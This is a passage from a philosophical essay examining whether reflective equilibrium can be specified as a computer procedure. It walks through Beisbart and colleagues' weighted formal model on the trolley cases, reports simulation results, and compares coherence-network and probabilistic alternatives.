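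Michael W. Schmidt has tried to reduce the method to a minimum. As Brun and colleagues summarise his definition, the reasoner starts from her current beliefs and the theories she thinks relevant, is prepared to revise any belief, considers the widest possible set of beliefs as a whole, and identifies the most plausible system that her time and resources allow. He intends these conditions to be jointly sufficient, but a reasoner would need nearly all of the six missing pieces to judge which system is "most plausible".

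Most of what the method needs already exists in linguistics, which Millgram calls its home turf. A linguist collects native speakers' verdicts on a wide range of utterances, writes rules that classify the utterances mostly as the speakers do, and overrules the speakers on some of the rest. She ends with a set of rules and a list of exceptions. She has reason to trust the verdicts because a language is a means of communication and couldn't work if its speakers were usually wrong about how to use it. Both the procedure and the reason for trusting the verdicts come from facts about language. Millgram thinks the method suits only certain subjects, because no real method works for every problem. He does not count moral theory among its successes.

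### Order, loops and ties

Even if a designer filled in all six pieces, the program might reach different results depending on the order of its steps, or never finish. Daniel Bonevac argued in "Reflection without Equilibrium" (2004) that reflection need not reach an equilibrium and that the order in which a reasoner handles conflicts matters. Beisbart and Brun connect the importance of order to limited resources. A reasoner who can't explore every order has to pick one, and her choice may determine the result.

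For example, suppose a program follows this rule: when a principle conflicts with a judgment, keep the principle if it has already accounted for two judgments, and otherwise drop it. The program starts with the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one. It considers the judge's case first, then the footbridge, then the bystander. The principle accounts for the judgments in the first two cases, so the program keeps it and gives up the judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley.

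Suppose the program takes the bystander first instead. The principle has not yet accounted for any judgments, so the program drops it and moves to its next candidate, the principle about killing as a means, which accounts for all three judgments. The two runs use the same judgments, candidates and rule, but they end with opposite verdicts on the bystander.

To fix this, a reasoner could try the cases in every order and compare the results. Three cases have only six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million. Beisbart and Brun accept that an ideal reasoner could try them all, but doubt that anyone could write a general rule for picking the best order in advance.

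In people, order can also change the judgments themselves. According to the Stanford entry, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the influence. A program reading from a fixed list of judgments would avoid this effect, but it would still depend on the order of its own steps.

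It is just as easy to write a program that never finishes. Suppose a program follows two rules. If its current principle conflicts with a judgment, it switches to one that accounts for all the judgments. If a simpler principle accounts for most of them, it switches to the simpler one. Both rules are sensible, since philosophers want a theory to be simple and to fit the judgments. On the trolley cases, the program would adopt the simple principle against killing one to save five. That principle conflicts with the judgment about the bystander, so the program would switch to the principle about means. But the first principle is simpler and accounts for most of the judgments, so the program would switch back and repeat the cycle forever. A programmer could easily detect the loop and halt the program, but she would then have to say which principle it should keep, and that depends on how much simplicity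 matters compared with fit.

Beisbart and Brun agree that the process has no guaranteed end, and describe one such case as "garbage in, nothing out". If the judgments are bad enough, the reasoner never reaches an equilibrium and so never gets a strong justification for them. This is a good reply to critics who fear that the method would justify bad judgments. It is less reassuring to a designer, because a program may also never finish just because its pair of rules is bad.

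McPherson objects that the method is indeterminate. If the reasoner adjusts as she deems appropriate, several adjustments are admissible at each conflict, and nothing in the method selects one. This objection doesn't depend on the order of adjustments or on whether the process loops. According to the Stanford entry, critics such as McPherson worry that such a procedure can't tell anyone what to believe, or that its outcome is arbitrary.

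Beisbart and Brun reply that every theory of justification has this problem, because standards can conflict and leave two positions equally justified. They point to quantum mechanics, where physicists have several theories of why measurements give definite results. Two of them, Bohmian mechanics and the GRW theory, each do better than the other by some standards, but nobody would try to solve that problem with a new theory of justification.

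The reply works for genuine ties, but to call two positions tied, someone must already have compared them by stated standards. When Rawls's reader wonders whether to give up the principle or the judgment about the bystander, she may be facing a tie, or she may only lack a rule that would have settled the matter. McPherson's objection is strongest in the second situation. (How often open choices lead separate reasoners apart is a further question, and one that people have since studied by simulation.)

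### A full application by hand

Kenneth Walden defends the method because of the openness its critics object to. He thinks nobody can say much about the right inputs, methods and standards before an inquiry begins, though he grants that a particular project can give the method a more definite form. Rechnitzer, in *Applying Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), tried to give it such a form for a whole project. The abstract of the dissertation behind the book, *Applying reflective equilibrium* (2018), calls the work the first explicit and detailed case study of the method.

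She studied precautionary principles, which call for action against serious harm even when the harm is uncertain, and began with two well-known ones. Under the Rio principle, from a 1992 United Nations conference, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The Wingspread principle came from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists. As stated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it calls for precautions against a threat to health or the environment even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on those who propose the activity in question.

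Rechnitzer alternated between two kinds of step over seven rounds. In one, she assessed candidate principles against her current judgments and against "theoretical virtues", qualities such as simplicity and scope that make a theory good. In the other, she adjusted her judgments to the principle she had chosen and looked for further judgments that might be relevant.

| Round | Principles | Judgments |
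|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess the Rio and Wingspread principles | Add judgments about threats, knowledge and precautionary measures |
| 2 | Work out a definition of "precautionary measures" | Revise judgments about which measures count |
| 3 | Build a new candidate, and compare it with a Rawlsian and a utilitarian principle | Adjust to the Rawlsian principle |
| 4 | Compare five candidates and move to a maximin principle, on which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad | Adjust to the maximin principle |
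| 5 | Develop a version for threats to rights | Adjust to that version |
| 6 | Move to a three-part approach to threats to rights | Adjust to that approach |
| 7 | Check for equilibrium | Check for equilibrium |

Before the first round, she had to decide what the process was for. She found that philosophers use reflective equilibrium for at least four purposes: to justify principles, to decide a particular moral problem, to structure group discussions, and to reconstruct past debates. She chose to justify principles, with a single reasoner instead of a group. She then had to choose the initial judgments, the virtues that would count, the background theories and information, and the first candidate principles. To compare principles, she had to define what it means for one to account for judgments better than another. She also needed a policy for trading off fit with the judgments against the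 virtues, a way to handle the order of steps, and a test for when to stop.

Changing any of these choices would not break a rule in Goodman or Rawls, but a designer could still copy most of them into a program as settings.

Round 2 would be harder to copy. Rechnitzer found partway through that her judgments and principles depended on an unclear phrase, "precautionary measures", and she stopped to define it before building a new candidate. In round 5 she similarly explained "incommensurable" in terms of one kind of good outranking another, so that past some threshold no amount of the lesser good makes up for the greater. She then had to look for the threshold. A program with a fixed vocabulary couldn't take these steps, because its designers would have to define every term before they knew which ones would cause trouble.

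The publisher's description, which the bookseller IberLibro reproduces, calls the process open-ended and claims that it "puts real constraints on the justification process". A publisher's claim is weak evidence, but the record gives some support for thinking that the method constrained Rechnitzer and that she wasn't simply writing up her own opinions in stages. She built a candidate of her own over the first three rounds, then chose the Rawlsian principle over it. She later abandoned the Rawlsian principle, and then two of its successors. That is more than the reshuffling of initial prejudices that Brandt expected from the method. However, this was a single run by the person who wrote the specification, and a second person using it might have selected different judgments in round 1.

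### A conception that survives the objections

Beisbart and Brun noticed that defenders of reflective equilibrium tend to answer each objection with whichever version of the method suits it. They asked whether any single version could answer all the main objections, worked through eight objections, and concluded that one can.

On their version, a position is in reflective equilibrium to the extent that it meets four conditions. Its judgments and theory cohere with each other and with background theories. The theory does justice to the reasoner's goals, including virtues such as simplicity. The final judgments respect the ones she put in, so that she is still addressing the same subject. Some of the final judgments are credible independently of how well they fit with the rest. The aim is to understand a subject by means of a theory, and the resulting justification need not indicate truth.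 Full reflective equilibrium is an ideal that real reasoners can only approach.

This is a better answer to the emptiness objection than Scanlon's, because it rules out some results as well as some theories of justification. Someone who picks a theory at random and bends every judgment to fit it fails to respect her starting judgments, and someone who declares her present opinions to be her principles has no systematic theory. A designer could test a program's output for both faults.

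Part of the defence, however, is to lower expectations. Beisbart and Brun deny that the method must lead to a unique result, that anyone must be able to reach the ideal state, and that general rules could remove every arbitrary choice along the way. They warn that such a defence becomes uninteresting if it rejects too many expectations, and I don't think theirs rejects too many. But someone designing a machine reasoner needs much of what they set aside. They leave open how much independent credibility is enough, and whether anyone can state general rules for adjustment, formally or otherwise. They also avoid the word "method" because it might suggest a recipe.

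### Recipe, standard and practice

Writers use the name "reflective equilibrium" for a recipe, a standard and a description of good practice. Goodman's remark about rules and inferences sounds like a recipe, a series of steps that a person or machine can carry out to get a result. Beisbart and Brun's four conditions are a standard, a test for a finished set of beliefs, however someone arrived at them. The Stanford entry describes good practice, calling reflective equilibrium "a formal expression of standard methodological practice". Such a description tells a trained reader what careful philosophers do and can be used for guidance. Wibren van der Burg, who has developed a pragmatist version, readily accepts that it is not a strict method.

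People can work from a description of good practice because they make the decisions it leaves open, as Rechnitzer did in every round. A program made of explicit rules can't make decisions its rules don't cover, so it needs a complete step-by-step procedure.

But a precise enough standard can provide a recipe. If there are finitely many possible positions and the standard gives each a score, the program can generate them all and keep the best. It needs Goodman's back-and-forth only to save time. The formal model that Beisbart, Betz and Brun published in 2021 supplies a standard of this kind, along with rules for the steps. A recipe without a standard is much less useful. In the order example, both runs ended in agreement, and someone with only the recipe couldn't say which result was better.

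This assumes that the steps matter only as a way of reaching a good state. Beisbart and Brun describe an opposing view, on which a position is justified because the reasoner reached it by following the right procedure. On that view, searching every position and keeping the best one would not justify it, however high it scored. They leave the dispute open, so a designer would have to take a side to know whether such a search is acceptable.

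Many philosophers can accept reflective equilibrium because the usual description leaves so much open. A designer who specifies the candidate principles, how much simplicity counts and how to break ties will have a version that many of them would reject. So she can't cite their agreement on the general idea as a reason to trust her program, and has to defend each of those choices separately.

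## A formal model that a computer can run

Beisbart and colleagues published their model in 2021 to answer a doubt, which they trace to Williamson, about whether anyone can spell out reflective equilibrium consistently. If they could write the method as rules that a computer could follow to produce results, at least one consistent version would exist. The rules specify how to resolve a conflict and when to stop. The user has to supply the starting judgments, the candidate principles and the facts about what implies what, all as sentences from a fixed list. She also has to supply three numbers that earlier philosophers had never needed to state.

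### Sentences, judgments and theories

The user first writes a pool of sentences that bear on the topic. The pool must contain the negation of every sentence in it and must stay fixed during a run. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with the four trolley sentences and their negations. Sentences 1 to 3 are the verdicts that the judge must not frame the innocent person, that the bystander may divert the trolley, and that no one may push the man off the bridge. Sentence 4 is the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one person.

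The user also supplies a list of valid arguments whose premises and conclusions come from the pool. Freivogel's list has three arguments, in which sentence 4 implies sentence 1, sentence 3, and the negation of sentence 2. Anyone who accepts sentence 2 therefore has to reject sentence 4. The program treats the arguments as valid without checking them, whatever the user's reason for including them.

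The reasoner's judgments are a set of sentences from the pool. She can accept a sentence, accept its negation, or have no view on it. She may not accept both a sentence and its negation, but her judgments can still contain a contradiction that only becomes clear from the arguments. For example, she could start out accepting both sentences 2 and 4.

A theory is also a set of sentences from the pool, and its members are its principles. Any sentence can be a principle, even a verdict on a single case, which is looser than ordinary usage. A theory must be fully consistent, so no theory contains both 2 and 4. A theory's content is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves. The theory whose only principle is sentence 4 has the content 1, not-2, 3 and 4. The theory with principles 1, 2 and 3 has the content 1, 2, 3 and not-4.

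This small pool allows 81 possible sets of judgments, because the reasoner can take any of three attitudes to each of four sentences, and 62 possible theories, including the empty one. Both numbers grow so quickly with the size of the pool that the exhaustive search described below is practical only for small pools.

### The three measures and the total score

Each measure uses the formula G(x) = 1 − x² to turn an amount of disagreement, x, into a score between 0 and 1. With no disagreement, x is 0 and the score is 1. Because x is squared, the score falls slowly at first and faster as disagreement grows.

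Account measures how well the theory fits the judgments. The program goes through the sentences one by one, treating each sentence and its negation as a pair, and adds up penalties:

- 1 if the theory implies the opposite of what the reasoner judges;
- 1 if the reasoner has a judgment and the theory implies nothing either way;
- 0.3 if the theory implies something and the reasoner has no view;
- 0 if they agree or neither takes a position.

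If N is the number of pairs, which is four in the trolley pool, then

account = 1 − (sum of penalties ÷ N)²

The smaller penalty of 0.3 gives the reasoner an incentive to accept what her theory implies. It also fits Goodman's talk of agreement, since a theory that implies much that a person hasn't accepted doesn't fully agree with her judgments.

Systematicity depends on the theory alone. It falls with the number of principles and rises with the number of sentences they imply:

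systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences in the theory's content)²

The empty theory scores 0. Any theory with a single principle scores 1.

Faithfulness compares the reasoner's present judgments with the ones she started from. The penalty is 1 for each initial judgment that she now denies or no longer holds, and new judgments cost nothing:

faithfulness = 1 − (number of initial judgments lost ÷ N)²

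The total score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function Z, is a weighted sum:

Z = (account weight × account) + (systematicity weight × systematicity) + (faithfulness weight × faithfulness)

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Given the initial judgments, a global optimum is a pair of theory and judgments that no other pair outscores. Even a global optimum can contain a conflict, because high scores on two measures can make up for a lower score on the third. The full equilibrium state is therefore stricter. It is a global optimum in which the judgments are exactly the theory's content. A weaker grade requires only that the judgments and the theory be consistent with each other.

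### The trolley cases in numbers

A run alternates between two steps. In the first, the program holds the judgments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest total. In the second, it holds the theory fixed and adopts the set of judgments that gives the highest total. If several options tie, it keeps the current one if that is among them, and otherwise picks one at random. It stops when it reaches a fixed point, where neither step changes anything.

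Freivogel's reasoner starts with judgments 1, 2 and 3, and with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. In the first step faithfulness is 1 for every theory, because the judgments haven't changed yet. These are the scores of some of the candidates:

| Principles | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
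| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.894 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 1 | 1 | 0.863 |

In the first row, sentence 4 contradicts the judgment about the bystander, which adds a penalty of 1, and the reasoner has no view yet on sentence 4 itself, which adds another 0.3. Dividing 1.3 by 4 gives 0.325, whose square is about 0.106, so account is 1 − 0.106, or 0.894. The total is 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 + 0.10, or about 0.942.

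The theory in the second row fits the judgments almost perfectly because it consists of them, but it scores lower overall because it needs three principles to imply four sentences. No theory that leaves the bystander free to divert the trolley scores above 0.909, so the program adopts sentence 4.

It then revises the judgments to suit. Whichever attitude she takes to the bystander, she does best to combine it with sentences 1, 3 and 4, so three sets of judgments are worth comparing:

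| Judgment about the bystander | Account | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May divert the trolley | 0.938 | 1 | 0.966 |
| No view | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| May not divert the trolley | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

The program reverses the judgment. Dropping an initial judgment reduces faithfulness as much as denying it, so once the reasoner has dropped sentence 2, she can improve account slightly by accepting its opposite. In any application of the model, when the theory contradicts an initial judgment, the program may keep the judgment or reverse it, but it never does better by leaving the question open. A person in the same position might well remain unsure.

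Two more steps change nothing, so the run ends with sentence 4 as the theory and 1, not-2, 3 and 4 as the judgments. This is a full equilibrium state and also the position Thomson argued for in 2008.

### Who decides about the bystander

Now suppose the reasoner cares much more about her starting judgments and much less about simplicity, with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.05 for systematicity and 0.40 for faithfulness. In the first step, the theory made of sentences 1, 2 and 3 scores 0.984 and sentence 4 scores 0.942. The program adopts the three principles, and the reasoner accepts not-4, the one further sentence they imply. The run ends with a total of 0.9875. The state in which the bystander must let the five die would score 0.975 with these weights.

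So the bystander may divert the trolley after all, and this too is a full equilibrium state. The sentences, arguments and starting judgments are the same as before. Account is perfect in both end states, so they differ only in the other two measures. Reversing the judgment lowers faithfulness by 0.0625, while keeping it lowers systematicity by 0.25. The two states tie when faithfulness has four times the weight of systematicity. If its relative weight is lower than that, the state with the reversed judgment scores higher, and if it is higher, the state that keeps the judgment does.

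Whoever sets the weights therefore determines the verdict. Rawls left such conflicts to the reasoner's choice, and in this model the user makes that choice before the run starts, by setting three weights. With a dozen sentences in the pool, she probably won't know which verdict she has chosen until she sees the result.

Reasons for preferring one set of numbers over another are hard to find. Freivogel searched a grid of settings for one that often led to full equilibrium states, and chose 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. That is a sensible way to prepare an experiment on such states, but it gives a moral reasoner no reason to think that simplicity matters three and a half times as much as staying close to her starting point. Beisbart and colleagues used 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their examples, and those numbers would also reverse the judgment about the bystander.

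They describe three attitudes a defender of the method could take toward the weights. She could hold that certain weights, or a narrow range of them, are part of reflective equilibrium itself, and look for the range that gives the most plausible results. She could let the weights depend on the topic. Or she could leave them to each reasoner, though the method's advice would then look arbitrary. The first is the most attractive to someone building a machine, but if she tunes the weights until the verdicts seem right to her, her own moral judgments shape the result without appearing on the list of judgments the program starts from.

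Whoever writes the pool of sentences influences the result as much as whoever sets the weights. In the run that saves the bystander's judgment, the "theory" is a list of the reasoner's original opinions, and Rawls had already remarked that nothing is gained by a separate principle for each case. The reasoner needs the principle about means and side effects, which Freivogel's pool doesn't contain. Suppose the user adds it as sentence 5, with arguments from it to sentences 1, 2 and 3. With the first set of weights, sentence 5 scores 0.992 in the opening step and sentence 4 scores 0.944. The run ends with sentence 5 as the theory and all three original judgments intact, at a total of exactly 1. All three measures are perfect, so no other state could score higher under any weights.

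The program reaches this result too easily. It ignores the internal structure of sentences, so it counts sentence 5 as one principle whether it is illuminating or just sentences 1, 2 and 3 joined by "and". Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and point out that the pool need not contain such conjunctions and that the user can leave complicated principles out of it. The user then has to decide, before the program runs, which principles are simple enough to be candidates. In the trolley case, that decision alone determines the program's conclusion about what the bystander may do.

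### Why every run stops

Beisbart and colleagues prove that their program can't loop forever, as the one with separate rules for fit and simplicity did. The proof is short:

1. In each step the current theory or the current set of judgments is among the options, so the total never falls.
2. When the current option ties for the best score, the program keeps it. It therefore makes a change only if the total goes up.
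3. Since every change raises the total, the program can never return to a state it has left.
4. A finite pool allows only finitely many states, so the changes must come to an end.

Unlike the looping program, this one uses the same score in both steps. The score gives simplicity and fit fixed weights, so simplicity can't count for more in one step and fit for more in the next.

The program can stop before it reaches the best result, as it does in the trolley run with weights of 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25. Principles 1, 2 and 3 win the first step by 0.947 to 0.942, and the reasoner then accepts not-4, for a total of 0.95. Her judgments now contradict sentence 4 in two places, so switching to it would lower the total to about 0.86. Switching to sentence 4 and also reversing the judgment about the bystander would raise the total to 0.984, but the program's rules let it change only the theory or the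 judgments in each step, not both.

There is also a proof that a run can reach every global optimum from some starting point. This guarantee is limited, because the starting point in the proof is the optimum's own set of judgments. The proof leaves open whether a reasoner who started with different judgments would reach the optimum.

A further proof shows that if several settings of the weights lead to the same global optima, so does every mixture of those settings, because the total is a weighted sum. An experimenter can therefore test only the corners of a region of weights, and if they all give the same optima, so does every setting inside it. The trolley example is less sensitive to the exact weights than it may look, since each of the two verdicts holds across a whole region of settings.

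### Tests on random cases

For their examples, Beisbart and colleagues used seven sentences, here lettered a to g, and their negations. Sentence a implies c, d, e and not-f. Sentence b implies e, f, g and not-d. The sentences aren't about anything, so the examples test only whether the program handles patterns of support and conflict reasonably.

In one example, the reasoner starts with b, c, d and e, which contain a hidden contradiction because b implies not-d. The program chooses sentence a as its theory, which accounts for c, d and e, and the reasoner gives up b. In another, the reasoner starts with c, d, e, not-f and g. Sentence a accounts for all of them except g, so the reasoner drops g. In a third, two candidate theories tie, and the program picks one at random. The paper describes these outcomes as what a careful philosopher would expect. That seems right, though examples this small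 are unlikely to produce surprises.

They then ran two larger tests, each of 500 runs. The first kept the same seven sentences and the same weights (0.35, 0.55 and 0.10) but started from random sets of judgments. In 95% of runs the fixed point was a global optimum, and 75% of those optima were full equilibrium states. The second test used the starting points of their worked examples and varied the weights at random. In 88% of runs the fixed point was a global optimum, and 65% of those optima were full equilibrium states. About 71% of all runs in the first test and 57% in the second therefore ended in a full equilibrium state, which they regard as the ideal.

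Those are good results for such a simple procedure, but both tests used a single network of arguments. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, varied the network as well. They generated 200 random networks, with pools of six to nine sentences plus their negations, and combined them with random starting judgments, 36 settings of the weights and four variants of the model, for 576,000 combinations in all.

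The variants come from two changes to the original. One replaces the curve 1 − x² with the straight line 1 − x, because, as Freivogel and Cacean observe, the original paper gives no reason for the square. The other limits each step to a change of attitude towards a single sentence, where the original program looks through every possible theory or set of judgments. This is closer to what people do, and much cheaper to compute. For each variant, Freivogel and Cacean measured how many fixed points were global optima and how many of the global optima some run reached:

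| Variant | Fixed points that were global optima | Global optima reached |
|---|---|---|
| Original: curve, full search in each step | 76% | 49% |
| Straight line, full search in each step | 73% | 33% |
| Curve, one sentence per step | 33% | 27% |
| Straight line, one sentence per step | 45% | 14% |

The original program does better on both measures, but its 76% is well below the 95% and 88% of the first tests. Those figures were probably higher partly because the network was tidy, with two sentences that each accounted for most of the others. The third column shows that even the original program missed about half of the best positions.

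The share of full equilibrium states was rather low overall, although it was acceptable with some settings of the weights. The straight-line variants provably follow a more regular pattern. If account weighs more than faithfulness, every global optimum is a full equilibrium state. If faithfulness weighs more, every global optimum keeps all the initial judgments. This is because, on a straight line, each conflict between the theory and an initial judgment lowers account by a fixed amount if the reasoner keeps the judgment, and lowers faithfulness by a fixed amount if she gives it up. The larger weight therefore decides every conflict. With the curve, the effect of one more conflict depends on how many there are already, so the same reasoner can follow the theory on one sentence and keep her old judgment on another. On the trolley pool, the straight line and the curve give the same verdicts,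 both with the weights that favor simplicity and with those that favor faithfulness.

Reflective equilibrium aims at agreement among judgments, so a program that follows it should not end with contradictory ones. Freivogel and Cacean report in their chapter *Consistency* that about 55% of the random starting sets were consistent with all the arguments in their network, compared with about 73% of the original model's fixed points. A run therefore tends to remove hidden contradictions, as defenders of reflective equilibrium have long claimed, but roughly a quarter of the fixed points still contain one. All four variants did better on consistency when account weighed more than faithfulness.

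The report also found a flaw in the measure of systematicity. The measure is supposed to reward theories that imply a lot, but any theory with one principle scores a perfect 1, whether it implies twenty sentences or only itself. In the trolley pool, "the judge must not frame the innocent person", which covers one case, scores the same as "let five die if saving them requires killing one", which covers three. Only the measure of account favours the broader principle. Freivogel and Cacean considered several replacements and listed six requirements for such a measure. The best replacement meets five of them, but they don't recommend adopting it yet.

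The flaw also shows why the model needs faithfulness. If faithfulness has zero weight, any one-principle theory reaches the maximum total as soon as the reasoner accepts exactly what it implies. A reasoner who began by condemning the framing of innocent people could end with the opposite view as her only principle and still get the maximum total. Freivogel and Cacean therefore left such extreme settings out of their runs.

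They conclude that no variant beats the others on every test and that none is clearly inadequate. How well a variant does depends on the network, the size of the pool and, most of all, the weights. A setting that is good for one purpose can be bad for another. In the original model, for instance, fixed points are more often global optima when systematicity weighs heavily and account lightly, but consistency improves when account outweighs faithfulness. A user who has independent reasons for a particular range of weights can use the report to choose a variant for that range, but the report doesn't provide those reasons.

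### What the model takes as given

All the program's information about trolleys comes from the user. She writes the sentences, decides which imply which, lists the starting judgments and sets the weights, and the program works out what follows. The pool lacked a principle in the bystander's case, and the program can't detect such a gap. It also can't rewrite an unclear sentence. Rechnitzer stopped in the middle of her study of precaution to define "precautionary measures", and a change like that would require a new pool and a new run.

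The user's list of arguments matters just as much. To infer from sentence 4 that no one may push the man off the bridge, she must assume that the fall would kill him. The model has no place for that assumption unless she adds it to the pool as another sentence. Beisbart and colleagues also count a judgment as accounted for only if the theory strictly implies it. They recognise this may be too demanding, because a theory can make a judgment likely without implying it, and also too lax, because implying something is not always explaining it. They suggest that the user could address the first problem by including inductive arguments in the list, and the second by restricting which arguments it may contain.

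The model also treats all starting judgments as equally firm. Someone who was certain about the judge and hesitant about the bystander would get the same result as someone with the opposite feelings. Its authors left out degrees of commitment to keep the number of adjustable settings low, and say that adding them to account and faithfulness would be straightforward. They would matter a good deal for a machine reasoner, because they are one of the few ways the strength of a conviction, rather than a general preference for simplicity or for leaving judgments unchanged, could affect which side is revised.

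Beisbart and colleagues call it a model of narrow reflective equilibrium because its only parts are judgments and a theory. It is broader than the usual narrow form in one respect. In every theory step the program compares all the theories that the pool can express, including ones that fit the judgments badly, whereas a person in narrow equilibrium might never look beyond the principles she began with. The model still has no background theories from which a reasoner could argue for or against a principle.

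Background theories could be added to the model in two ways. The first needs no change to the program. The user treats the listed arguments as those that are valid given the background theories, so any theory or set of judgments that counts as consistent is also consistent with that background. The trolley example already does this, since its three arguments assume ordinary facts about falls and trolleys. The second is to put a background theory into the pool explicitly, hold it fixed, and forbid the judgments, the theory, or both from contradicting what the background theory implies.

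Either change would let facts and outside theories limit the choice of principles. If the user added to the background a psychological claim that people can't live by some principle, along with the premise that nobody should accept such a principle, the program would have to choose another. But the reasoner's judgments could never count against the background, whereas Daniels wanted every level to be open to revision. The model also can't test his independence constraint, because it doesn't record why a reasoner accepts a sentence.

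The double jeopardy rule shows the difference. Britain relaxed its ban on retrying acquitted people after DNA testing changed what a second trial could establish. In the model, that change would belong to the background, so a program that started before DNA testing would keep the old rule until the user rewrote its list of arguments and ran it again.

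## Other formal versions and the cost of computing them

In Beisbart and colleagues' model, background beliefs stay fixed during a run, so a reasoner's judgments can never count against them. An older approach, which Thagard and Verbeurgt set out in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), puts judgments, principles and factual beliefs into a single network, where the reasoner can give up any of them. They meant it to cover much more than ethics, including how people recognise words and form impressions of strangers.

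### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

A coherence problem consists of elements, which are representations such as sentences or goals, and weighted constraints, each linking two elements. A positive constraint links elements that fit together, for example because one explains the other. The reasoner satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative constraint links elements that conflict, and she satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. The coherence of her choices is the total weight of the constraints they satisfy, and the problem is to accept or reject each element so that this total is as high as possible.

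In ethics, the elements are principles and judgments. Positive constraints link principles to the judgments they justify, and negative constraints link inconsistent elements. In the trolley cases, sentence 4 (let five die if saving them requires killing one) justifies sentence 1 (the judge must not frame the innocent person) and sentence 3 (no one may push the man). It conflicts with sentence 2 (the bystander may divert the trolley). Suppose each positive constraint has a weight of 1 and the negative one a weight of 2. There are sixteen ways to divide four sentences, and these are the ones that matter:

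| Accepted | Rejected | Weight satisfied | Total with a bonus of 1 for each of sentences 1 to 3 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 2 | 5 |

Without the bonus, Thomson's later position ties for first place with its exact reverse, which rejects the ban on framing innocent people. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) show in *Chapter 6 - Coherence*, part of an online textbook, that every such network has this kind of tie. A constraint depends only on whether two elements get the same treatment, so swapping all the accepted elements with all the rejected ones never changes the total. By this measure, someone who reversed every belief she had would be exactly as coherent as before.

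The usual fix is to favour some elements in advance. Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish three kinds of coherence problem. A pure problem favours no elements. A foundational problem accepts certain elements outright. A discriminating problem gives certain elements an advantage but can still reject them if they fit badly with the rest. The bonus in the last column makes the trolley network a discriminating problem and makes Thomson's position the only best answer. This kind of advantage resembles Elgin's weak presumption in favour of initial commitments.

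In science, the favoured elements are the results of observation and experiment, which have some connection to the world. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that ethics is harder, and that it is not obvious how to defend judgments such as "it is permissible to eat some animals but not people". Thagard answers that ethical questions also involve factual ones, so ethics can have some of the objectivity of observation. That may help with animals, where facts about their experience matter, but no observation bears on whether the bystander may divert the trolley. In the trolley case, sentences 1 to 3 have to get the bonus only because the reasoner believes them, and someone has to set its size. If the bonus for each judgment is above 2, she keeps all three.

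The total is then the same whether she accepts or rejects sentence 4, even though it contradicts sentence 2. Consistency is only one more weighted constraint, so satisfying other constraints can make up for violating it. A larger weight on the negative constraint would fix this case. A deeper limitation is that every constraint links exactly two elements. Sentence 4, "the fall would kill the man" and "someone may push him" can't all be true, but any two of them can, so no constraint between two elements expresses the conflict. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge this and note that constraints on three or more elements are very difficult to compute.

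### Ethics in one network

Thagard and Verbeurgt also propose constraints between ethical principles and empirical beliefs, for instance about human nature. This is close to wide reflective equilibrium. In the double jeopardy case, a negative constraint would link the ban on retrials to the belief that a second trial could now establish guilt. As support for that belief grew, a program could drop the ban without anyone rewriting its list of arguments. It could also reject the belief to keep the ban, which would be less sensible.

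*Computational models of ethical decision-making* (Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker, 2017) applies reflective equilibrium to machine ethics, for systems that work alongside people in uncertain situations where several ethical principles may apply and conflict. The method combines reflective equilibrium with a theory of multiple kinds of coherence and treats the problem as constraint satisfaction. The program assesses the principles together and handles conflicts according to context. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) reports that a 2016 version was meant to support both an artificial ethical advisor and the design of decision-making models. Jonker and colleagues want people and machines to reflect together, because they don't think wide reflective equilibrium offers anything like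 an algorithm for moral decisions.

Beisbart and colleagues object that the models by Thagard and by Yilmaz and colleagues don't separate the reasoner's commitments from her theory. They argue that a model doesn't capture the core of reflective equilibrium without a separate theory to test the commitments against.

The objection is partly fair. Thagard and Verbeurgt list principles and judgments as different kinds of element, but their definition of coherence doesn't use the distinction. A principle is therefore either accepted or rejected, and the reasoner can't hold it as a candidate while she works out whether she believes it. The definition also doesn't penalise a theory for having many principles. If the user added a separate principle for each verdict, the network would gain coherence by accepting each one along with its verdict.

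The objection has less force against the network as an account of the final state, because in full equilibrium a single list of accepted sentences contains both the theory and the judgments. The designer could also repair part of the fault by labelling some elements as principles and applying a small penalty for each one accepted. She would then have to choose the size of the penalty, much as the user of the weighted-score model has to choose a weight for systematicity.

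### A probabilistic version

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén avoids these weights by treating judgments as credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. In his account, a reasoner accepts a theory by adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do, and she can do this without being confident that the theory is true.

Dellsén rejects the rule of accepting any claim with a credence above some threshold, such as 0.75. Under that rule, a reasoner would accept two independent claims with credences of 0.8 each but not their conjunction, which has a credence of 0.64. It would then use each claim as a premise but refuse to use both together.

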